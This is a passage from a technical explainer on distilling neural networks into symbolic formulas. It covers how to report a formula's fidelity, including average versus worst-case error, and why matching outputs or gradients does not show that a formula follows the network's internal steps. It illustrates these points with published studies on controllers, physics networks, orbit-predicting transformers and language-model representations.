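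In *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026) trained a network to predict the rates of change of a system in which a magnet floats above a coil. They then used a genetic search to find formulas that approximate the network. A formula of complexity 30 matched the rates best, but one of complexity 23 was more accurate when they simulated whole trajectories. Trajectory error stopped falling at a complexity of about 25.

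Kötz and colleagues took the rates from the network, but they appear to have compared the trajectories with recordings of the magnet system. The longer formula may therefore have done worse on trajectories partly because it copied the network's mistakes more closely. Comparing the formulas' trajectories with the network's own, simulated from the same starting points, would test this. In any case, they chose their formula by trajectory error because they needed trajectories.

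### Average and worst-case error

The earlier line x − 1/6, fitted to the network that computes x² on inputs from 0 to 1, has a root-mean-square error of 0.075, but its error reaches 0.167 at both ends of that range. The line x − 1/8 has a larger root-mean-square error, 0.085, but its error never exceeds 0.125. Which line is better depends on whether a single large error would do harm.

The difference can be much greater in practice. Behmer and colleagues' formula for the Hubble parameter, which describes how fast the universe expands, had an average error of 1.68% and a maximum error of 10.50%.

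Testing more inputs doesn't rule out rare failures. If a formula passes on 1,000 random inputs, the analyst can be 95% confident only that it fails on less than about 0.3% of inputs drawn the same way. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) describes parts of a transformer with short symbolic programs. One program, which chooses a closing quotation mark, agreed with the network on every example in the dataset. A solver, which searches systematically for violations of a logical statement, then found a three-token input on which the program chose a double quote and the network chose a single one.

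For small networks, software can sometimes prove a limit on the worst error. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (2025) trains networks to imitate known functions, using a loss that includes both the average and the largest gap between network and function in each batch. A verification program then tries to prove that the gap stays below a set limit. The same kind of proof could work for a distilled formula, with the formula as the known function and the target network as the imitation.

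With a single input, a fine grid of queries may be enough to bound the worst gap. The gap between x² and x − 1/6 changes by at most 1 per unit of x in this range. If the queries are 0.01 apart, no input is more than 0.005 from a query, so the worst gap is at most 0.005 larger than the largest gap measured.

In *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023) trained a network to swing a simulated pendulum upright and hold it there, then used PySR to find short formulas for the force the network applies. The best possible score is 0. The network averaged −149, while a formula fitted only to imitate it averaged −1,061. Adjusting the formulas' constants to improve the score brought them close to the network's performance, but the formulas then reflected that tuning as well as the network.

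Next, they changed how the simulator calculates motion. The simulator advances in small time steps, and the two versions differ only in whether they compute each new position from the old velocity or the updated one.

| Controller | Average score, training simulator | Average score, other simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | −149 | −138 |
| Network with ten hidden neurons | −157 | −304 |
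| Formula tuned by random search | −165 | −659 |
| Formula tuned by gradients | −207 | −604 |

The formulas seemed nearly as good as the network until a small change in the simulator made them far worse. Cyranka and colleagues also proved that under some settings the formulas can leave the pendulum repeating a cycle forever without settling upright. This can happen with the formula tuned by gradients even in the training simulator.

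A search for the worst starting positions over 1,000 steps in the training simulator found a lowest score of −426.4 for the network and −9,869.6 for a formula. The formula's score is −π² per step, which is the score for a pendulum hanging motionless straight down, and both printed formulas apply no force in that position. This failure may happen only from a very precise starting position. The cycles are more worrying, because a pendulum that starts near one stays near it.

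Cyranka and colleagues suggest that controllers with more parameters are more robust. The table is consistent with this, but it covers only a few controllers for one simple task. They found a similar pattern on one other task. Their original network wasn't entirely robust either.

### What a fidelity report should state

An error figure is hard to use unless the reader knows which inputs it was measured on. Somani makes the set of inputs part of his claim. He proves that one modified circuit behaves correctly on 1,280 listed prompts and publishes a counterexample from outside that list. The equivalent for a distilled formula is to state the query distribution and test the formula on new inputs drawn from it.

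The report should also name the measure of accuracy and explain why it suits the formula's purpose. Average error in values may be enough for a fast substitute, but a formula meant to explain the effect of each input needs accurate slopes, and one that drives a simulation needs accurate trajectories. Including the accuracy lost with the simplest alternatives, such as a constant or a linear model, helps a reader judge how much the formula adds. In an earlier abstract, Tan and colleagues reported only that replacing layers caused "moderate performance degradation". Their revision gives perplexities along with two controls, which is far more informative.

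A report of the worst error should say how large it is, where it occurs, and whether it is a proven limit or only the largest error found. Errors outside the queried range need separate figures because they can be dozens of times larger, as they were for Jin and colleagues' sampler. Kötz and colleagues faced a related problem when they used their formula to search for inputs that make the magnet system break its safety rules. Where they had little data, the search could find violations that existed only in the formula, so they checked each one on the original system.

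A short report comparing the line x − 1/6 with the network that computes x² could give these figures. On inputs spread evenly from 0 to 1, the root-mean-square gap is 0.075. The largest gap is 0.167, at both ends, and the line's slope differs from the network's by up to 1. At x = 2, outside the queried range, the formula gives 1.83 and the network gives 4.

The paper on bias inheritance shows that, when errors are measured the same way on the same inputs, the formula's error relative to the truth differs from the network's by no more than the gap between formula and network. The formula can therefore correct a large error in the network only if it differs substantially from the network. For example, if the network misses the truth by 0.10 and the formula misses the network by 0.02, the formula misses the truth by between 0.08 and 0.12.

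For a Bayesian search, the prior, the tolerance σ and the number of queries belong in the report too. Showing several points on the fidelity–complexity curve would let readers choose the trade-off that suits their needs.

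## Whether a matching formula shows how the network computes

A fidelity report can show how closely a formula matches a network's outputs, but not whether the formula and the network compute them by the same steps. In the dial example, √(x²) matched the network's output at every input but used different steps, and the same can happen in any search that uses only the network's outputs.

### The argument from equal outputs

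The argument has two premises.

1. The search sees only inputs and outputs. Neither the prior nor the likelihood uses anything else about the network.
2. Different networks can compute the same function by different steps.

Two such networks give identical data for any set of queries, so each formula has the same posterior probability for both. A formula whose steps match those of one network can't match those of the other, and the posterior doesn't indicate which network produced the data.

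For example, two very small networks can compute max(x, y), the larger of two numbers, in different ways. Network P computes x + ReLU(y − x), and network Q computes y + ReLU(x − y), where ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). Each has a single ReLU unit and a connection that carries one input straight to the output. Removing the unit means setting its output to zero.

| | Network P | Network Q |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU unit's output at (1, 3) | 2 | 0 |
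| Network's output at (1, 3) | 3 | 3 |
| Output at (1, 3) without the unit | 1 | 3 |
| Network's output at (3, 1) | 3 | 3 |
| Output at (3, 1) without the unit | 3 | 1 |

Written as trees, both sets of steps have six nodes and use the same operators, so a prior based on size or operators can't separate them either. An analyst who starts out thinking the two mechanisms are equally likely should still think so after a million queries. If max is on the operator list, the posterior will favour the three-node formula max(x, y), which leaves out the steps of both networks.

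On a real computer, P and Q can differ in the last decimal places because x + (y − x) doesn't always round back to exactly y, but any realistic tolerance would hide the difference. An analyst could also have a good reason to favour one mechanism, for instance if similar networks turned out to use it. That evidence would come from examining the internals of those networks, and querying this one would add nothing to it.

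The argument doesn't imply that the formula's steps are wrong. The network's outputs rule out every mechanism that computes a different function, but they don't show which of the remaining mechanisms the network uses.

### When the outputs are enough

Many users need only a formula that gives the right outputs, even if it doesn't show the network's steps. They may want a fast substitute for the network, or want to know whether predicted risk rises with blood pressure. For these purposes, max(x, y) completely describes both P and Q. Wetzel calls this functional interpretation, as opposed to mechanistic interpretation, and classes his own method as functional.

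The steps matter when someone plans to change the network. Suppose an engineer compresses P and Q by storing their weights less precisely, and the weight on the ReLU unit's output drops from 1 to 0.9. At (1, 3), P's output falls to 2.8 while Q's stays at 3. An engineer who knows only the formula max(x, y) can't predict this difference, or the effects of pruning or further training. A matching formula also doesn't help find which component causes an error, or check whether a network that approves loans works out an applicant's age along the way.

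If a formula and a network agree on every input, the formula predicts the network's output correctly even if the two compute it by different steps. But an analyst usually knows only that they agree on the inputs tested. Knowing the steps gives the analyst a reason to expect or doubt agreement on other inputs.

### Matching gradients

Wetzel's method, from 2024, was an early attempt to find the quantity a classifier relies on without copying its outputs. He assumes that the network computes

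sigmoid(φ(g(x)))

where g is a short formula, φ is some invertible function that disguises it, and the sigmoid squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. A formula that matched the outputs would have to reproduce φ as well as g. Wetzel removes the sigmoid and compares gradients, which are lists of the slopes with respect to each input. By the chain rule, the gradient of φ(g) is the gradient of g multiplied by a single number, so the two lie along the same line at every input.

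Suppose g = x₁² + 2x₂² and the network computes g³. At (1, 1), the gradient of g is (2, 4) and that of g³ is (54, 108). Both become (0.447, 0.894) when scaled to length 1. A genetic search then looks for a formula whose scaled gradients match the network's.

Wetzel trained networks with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons on seven classification tasks. Six had a single known rule, and he reports recovering its exact form in four cases and a very good approximation in the other two. In one of those two, the true rule was x₁x₂/S > 1, where S stands for (x₃ − x₄)² + (x₅ − x₆)², and the search returned x₁x₂ − S. The two formulas put every point in the same class, because x₁x₂/S is greater than 1 exactly when x₁x₂ − S is greater than 0. The training labels therefore fit both equally well, and the network may have learned the difference rather than the ratio. Wetzel suggests instead that the search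 replaced the division with a rough approximation.

In the seventh task, the products x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ were either both above 1 or both below it, so either product alone was enough to classify a point. A formula search on the labels returned x₁x₂. Gradient matching on the network gave x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, and the network's output before the sigmoid correlated strongly with that sum and only weakly with either product. Wetzel concludes that replicating a network is not the same as interpreting it. However, the formula search used only the training data, not the network's outputs. The experiment therefore shows that a formula fitted to the training data can miss what the network learned, but it doesn't test symbolic distillation.

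Like equal outputs, matching gradients don't show that a formula and a network follow the same steps, because any two ways of computing the same function have the same gradient. For example, P and Q both have the gradient (0, 1) at (1, 3). The slope term that Behmer and colleagues added to their loss in 2026 uses the size of the slopes as well as their direction, but has the same limitation. Wetzel's method can also be applied to a single hidden neuron, which reveals something about the network's steps.

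### Distilling one part at a time

If the analyst records the ReLU unit's output along with the final output, the first premise no longer holds. At (1, 3) the unit gives 2 in P and 0 in Q. With a tolerance of 0.1, that one query favours the correct formula for the unit by 200 nats.

The same argument applies inside each part, because a part with 1,000 neurons is itself a network, and its outputs don't determine how it computes them. Splitting the network into single neurons would remove the ambiguity but bring back the full equation that the analyst wanted to avoid. The useful parts are those that compute something a short formula can describe, and whether a network has any depends a great deal on its design.

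Cranmer and colleagues trained graph networks on simulated particles. One part of the network, the edge model, takes two particles and produces a list of numbers called a message. The network adds up all the messages a particle receives, and a second part, the node model, turns the total into the particle's acceleration. This resembles Newtonian mechanics, where forces between pairs add up to a net force, but the training data doesn't label the messages as forces.

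If mass is ignored and a message has as many components as the force, each message in an accurate network must be a fixed linear mixture of the force components, such as (F_x + F_y, F_x − F_y). The node model must turn the message into the force for a particle with one neighbour, and the sum of the messages into the sum of the forces for a particle with several. Only a linear function does both, and it can be inverted when the message and the force have equally many components. If a message has 100 components and the force has two, the edge model can put almost anything into the remaining components, provided that the node model ignores it.

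Cranmer and colleagues measured this by checking how well a linear mixture of the true forces predicted the most variable message components. In eight simulations, R² was between 0.000 and 0.036 with 100 components, and between 0.947 and 1.000 when the number of components matched the dimensions of space. A penalty on large messages had a similar effect in six simulations but failed in the two with electric charges. The low values mean that the most variable of the 100 components carried something other than the force. They don't imply that the force was missing from the 100 components, since the node model still had to recover it.

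Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment in two dimensions with four force laws. Each network produced two message components, and distilling them gave eight formulas in all. The middle columns of the table show the average error in predicted acceleration.

| Messages | Charge | 1/r | 1/r² | Spring | Correct formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 components | 18.20 | 0.26 | 24.07 | 0.24 | 4 of 8 |
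| 100, with a size penalty | 18.06 | 0.32 | 21.67 | 0.20 | 6 of 8 |
| 100, pruned to 2 in training | 19.40 | 0.28 | 23.77 | 0.23 | 8 of 8 |
| 2 components | 19.12 | 0.25 | 25.25 | 0.16 | 8 of 8 |

The count is fairly generous, because it includes formulas with a small added constant and some that contain only one of the two coordinates. Even so, the networks predict about equally well, and their errors don't indicate which ones contain a force law that a search can find. The second premise therefore applies to real trained networks and not just toy ones, although these networks, unlike P and Q, don't compute exactly the same function.

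One of the successful formulas, for the spring, was

(1/r − 1.00)(0.89Δy + 1.86Δx) + 0.03

where r is the distance between the particles and Δx and Δy are its two components. The true force along each axis is proportional to (1/r − 1) times Δx or Δy, so this is the mixture that the derivation predicts.

Some ambiguity remains once mass is included again. For the 1/r and 1/r² laws, the formulas did not include the receiving particle's mass. As Tan and colleagues explain, the edge model can compute a force and leave the node model to divide by the mass, or it can compute the acceleration directly, with the same final output. More generally, the edge model could multiply its message by any nonzero function of the receiving particle's own properties, and the node model could then divide by that function.

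Splitting a network works best when its design forces each part to do one job. Tan and colleagues warn that without such constraints, a network may spread one relationship across several parts, none of which can be understood alone. The researchers knew that the particles interact in pairs and designed the networks accordingly. That is reasonable when looking for a law of physics, but nobody designs a language model around a known answer.

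### Five force laws from one network

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, used a network with no such structure, a transformer with 109 million parameters. They trained it on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted positions in new systems with an R² above 0.9999.

The transformer outputs positions, so they trained it further on examples of the gravitational force between a planet and its star. They then took 1,000 of its force predictions and used PySR to look for a formula in the two masses and the distance r. The true law is m₁m₂/r². They did this for five random samples and got five different formulas, among them

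- cos(cos(2.19m₁))
- sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)
- cos(cos(e^(m₂)))

As a control, Vafa and colleagues ran the same search on the predictions of a simple method that looks up the two most similar known cases using the true masses, positions and velocities. That search recovered Newton's law all five times. They conclude that the transformer "extrapolates as if it constructs different laws for each sample".

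This can't be literally true, because the five samples came from the same fine-tuned network and the same test set. Only the 1,000 points and the search's random choices differed between searches. If a short formula in m₁, m₂ and r had described the predictions well, the search should have kept finding it, as it did in the control. The five unrelated results suggest that no short formula fit much better than the others.

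The formulas themselves probably give little information about the network. Planets in these simulations have at most a thousandth of the Sun's mass, so cos(cos(2.19m₁)) is practically constant if m₁ is the planet's mass, and cos(cos(e^(m₂))) is practically constant if m₂ is. Whichever mass is the planet's, one of the five formulas makes the force almost the same everywhere. A sample from the posterior for any one of the five datasets would probably have contained formulas that disagreed in similar ways, giving the analyst reason not to read much into a single formula.

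The control also has a weakness, because its predictions follow Newton's law closely and the transformer's don't. The force can vary by a factor of more than a billion over the simulations' ranges of mass and distance, and the search scored absolute errors. So errors that are tiny compared with the strongest forces could be larger than most of the other forces. Repeating the search on the true forces, with errors of the transformer's size added, would show whether it could still find the law.

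A test without formulas gives better evidence about the network. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer separately on each of 100 small datasets, whose outputs were simple functions of the planets' true physical state. The fine-tuned copies often gave similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in similar states. This is good evidence that the transformer doesn't readily apply Newtonian mechanics to new tasks, which is what they set out to test. It is less direct evidence about how the original transformer predicts orbits, because each copy had been trained further on a different task.

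Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the transformer's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own list of initially random numbers. After training, a linear formula could recover the coordinates from those lists with an R² of only about 0.86, which is too imprecise for the network to compute distances accurately. Liu and colleagues fed in the coordinates directly, added noise to them during training, and varied the number of past positions that the transformer could use. They then looked for linear combinations of the transformer's internal activations that reproduced particular quantities.

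| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The transformer seems to work out a force, as Newton would, when given only two positions, but when given 100 it seems to fit an ellipse and continue the curve, as Kepler would. A network that predicts orbits accurately may therefore contain no force law for a search to find.

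These transformers come close to a real example of P and Q. On exact orbits around the same star, the two methods give the same next position, so you couldn't tell them apart by querying them on clean orbits. They are still different functions, since the one with 100 positions predicts more accurately over long periods, and moving only the oldest position could change its output but not the other's. The test is also limited, because an activation can contain a quantity that the network never uses, and, as Liu and colleagues point out, the analyst has to know in advance what to look for.

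### When the formula is more accurate than the network

The Lorenz system is a set of three equations whose solutions loop chaotically around two centres. Tan and colleagues simulated one long trajectory and used a random linear map to convert its three coordinates into ten observed quantities. They trained a network to predict how fast the ten quantities change. Its first layer compressed them to three numbers, a small network in the middle computed the rates of change of those three, and a final linear step converted these into rates for the ten quantities. The researchers then distilled the middle network into three formulas built from addition, subtraction and multiplication.

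On a later stretch of the same trajectory, the network's mean squared error was 8.18 and the formulas' was 15.65. Both are small compared with the data's variance of about 8,600. On 200 new trajectories with random starting points, however, the formulas had a substantially lower error than the network. Tan and colleagues suggest that the network had overfitted to its single trajectory by learning piecewise rules that don't generalise.

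The choice of operators probably helped. The Lorenz equations contain products of two coordinates, even after any linear change of coordinates. Formulas that use multiplication can express these products exactly and continue them outside the training data, whereas a ReLU network is piecewise linear and continues in straight lines. However, the formulas weren't the true law. Two of the three contain small terms that are products of three coordinates, which the Lorenz equations don't have in any linear coordinates. Those terms may reproduce the network's errors or be artifacts of the search.

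The formulas do much better than the network on new trajectories of the Lorenz system, so they must differ from the network there. Someone who used them to predict where the network fails would expect too few failures.

A prior that favours tidy laws can push a search in the same direction. Suppose the true law is x², and a network trained on inputs from 0 to 2 reproduces it there but continues in a straight line, computing 4x − 4 for larger inputs. At x = 5 the law gives 25 and the network gives 16. The exact formula for the network is

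x² − ReLU(x − 2)²

With squaring on the operator list, this formula has eight nodes and x² has two. If all the queries lie between 0 and 2, both formulas fit perfectly and the prior favours x². A single query at x = 3, where the network gives 8 instead of 9, reverses the preference. With a tolerance of 0.1, it lowers the log-likelihood of x² by 50 nats, while the prior penalty for the other formula's six extra nodes is only 12 nats, at 2 nats each.

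A prior that favours x² helps a scientist who judges formulas against the true law, as Strouwen does, but it hides a fault from someone checking whether the network is safe to use. A famous equation returned by the search is also weaker evidence about the network if the prior came from a collection of famous equations, because the result may reflect the collection as much as the network. Comparing the equation with a less tidy formula on inputs outside the training range would help to separate the two influences.

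### Replacing and editing parts of a network

An analyst can also replace part of the network with the formula that describes it, then check whether the network still works. Cranmer and colleagues built such hybrids, as did Tan and colleagues. If performance collapses, the formula has missed something that the rest of the network depends on.

Passing the substitution test is harder to interpret than failing it. The replaced part may matter little. Tan and colleagues, for example, replaced the least important language-model layers, and perplexity rose only slightly. Further training around the formula also weakens the test, because the other parts can adapt to the formula's errors. In the Lorenz experiment, retraining the outer layers lowered the formulas' error on the original trajectory from 15.65 to 12.66. Even a perfect substitute shows only that the formula gives the right outputs for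 that part.

Intervention is a stronger test, in which the analyst changes a quantity inside the network and checks whether the output changes as the proposed steps imply. For example, removing the ReLU unit at (1, 3) distinguishes P from Q in one run.

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, use both tests on a much larger scale. They ask how networks represent things with a structure, such as lists and sentences, and propose the equation

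E = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

E is the list of numbers the network produces for an input. Each f stands for an element, such as a letter, and each r for its position. The symbol ⊗ multiplies every number in f by every number in r, so (2, 1) and (1, 3) give a table with the rows (2, 6) and (1, 3). The equation adds the tables for all the elements, and W and b convert the total to the network's format.

McCoy and colleagues fix the form of this equation in advance and fit its numbers to the network, rather than searching for a formula. The equation looks short, but its lists usually have hundreds or thousands of entries. The analyst also has to propose what counts as a position. For a network that reversed lists of letters, counting from the right worked almost perfectly and counting from the left worked badly, which makes sense for that task.

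They tested four network designs on copying, reversing and interleaving lists of up to six letters. In each case they replaced the network's representation of the list with the one given by the equation and let the rest of the network produce the answer. When positions were counted from both ends, average accuracy was at least 0.973 in all 12 combinations of design and task. A scheme that defined a letter's position by its neighbours did worse despite having 729 possible positions instead of 21, so the success didn't come just from having more numbers to fit.

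The main experiment used GPT-OSS-20b, an open language model, on six tasks:

- arithmetic
- syllogisms
- predicting the output of short programs
- turning active sentences into passive ones
- changing past tense to present
- turning statements into questions

McCoy and colleagues replaced the model's representations of the task input in every layer, leaving only the instructions and other fixed text unchanged. When positions were defined separately for each task, accuracy stayed within 2.36 percentage points of the model's own, with the largest gap in arithmetic. Because so much was replaced at once, the model is unlikely to have succeeded without using the replacements.

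For the interventions, they edited the model's own representations one element at a time, subtracting the equation's term for the old element and adding its term for the new one. In −2 + 3 × −4, they changed the 3 to an 8, which should change the answer from −14 to −34. Edits of this type worked 97.8% of the time. Moving an adjective from the object of a sentence to its subject worked 98.0% of the time in the tense task. Across 31 types of edit, the average success rate was 90.3%. This is much stronger evidence than a match in outputs, because the edits come from the equation and the model responds to them as the equation predicts.

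The equation can be tidier than the network here too. In a separate test, McCoy and colleagues trained a decoder to reconstruct a complex sentence from a language model's representation of its final full stop. For GPT-OSS's middle layer, the decoder got 71% of the sentences exactly right from the model's own representation and 96% from the equation's. They take this as a sign that the model follows the equation's structure imperfectly and the equation removes the noise. But the equation receives the words and their positions directly, so it may also supply information that the model's representation had lost. McCoy and colleagues say that a successful equation may contain more than the network does.

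McCoy and colleagues claim only that their equation describes the structure of the representations, not how the network produces them. They compare their work to studying a finished feather rather than how feathers grow. Several other proposed schemes for combining elements with positions are special cases of the same equation, so its success doesn't show which of them the network uses.

A Bayesian search could use interventions as ordinary data. For P and Q, the analyst could add a third input s, which is 1 when the ReLU unit runs normally and 0 when it is removed. P then computes x + s × ReLU(y − x), and Q computes y + s × ReLU(x − y). If the network is P, the single query x = 1, y = 3, s = 0 lowers the log-likelihoods of Q's formula and the short formula max(x, y) by 200 nats each at a tolerance of 0.1. None of the Bayesian programs described here works this way. In a larger network, the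 analyst would have to choose which parts to switch on and off, since 1,000 units have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ on/off combinations.
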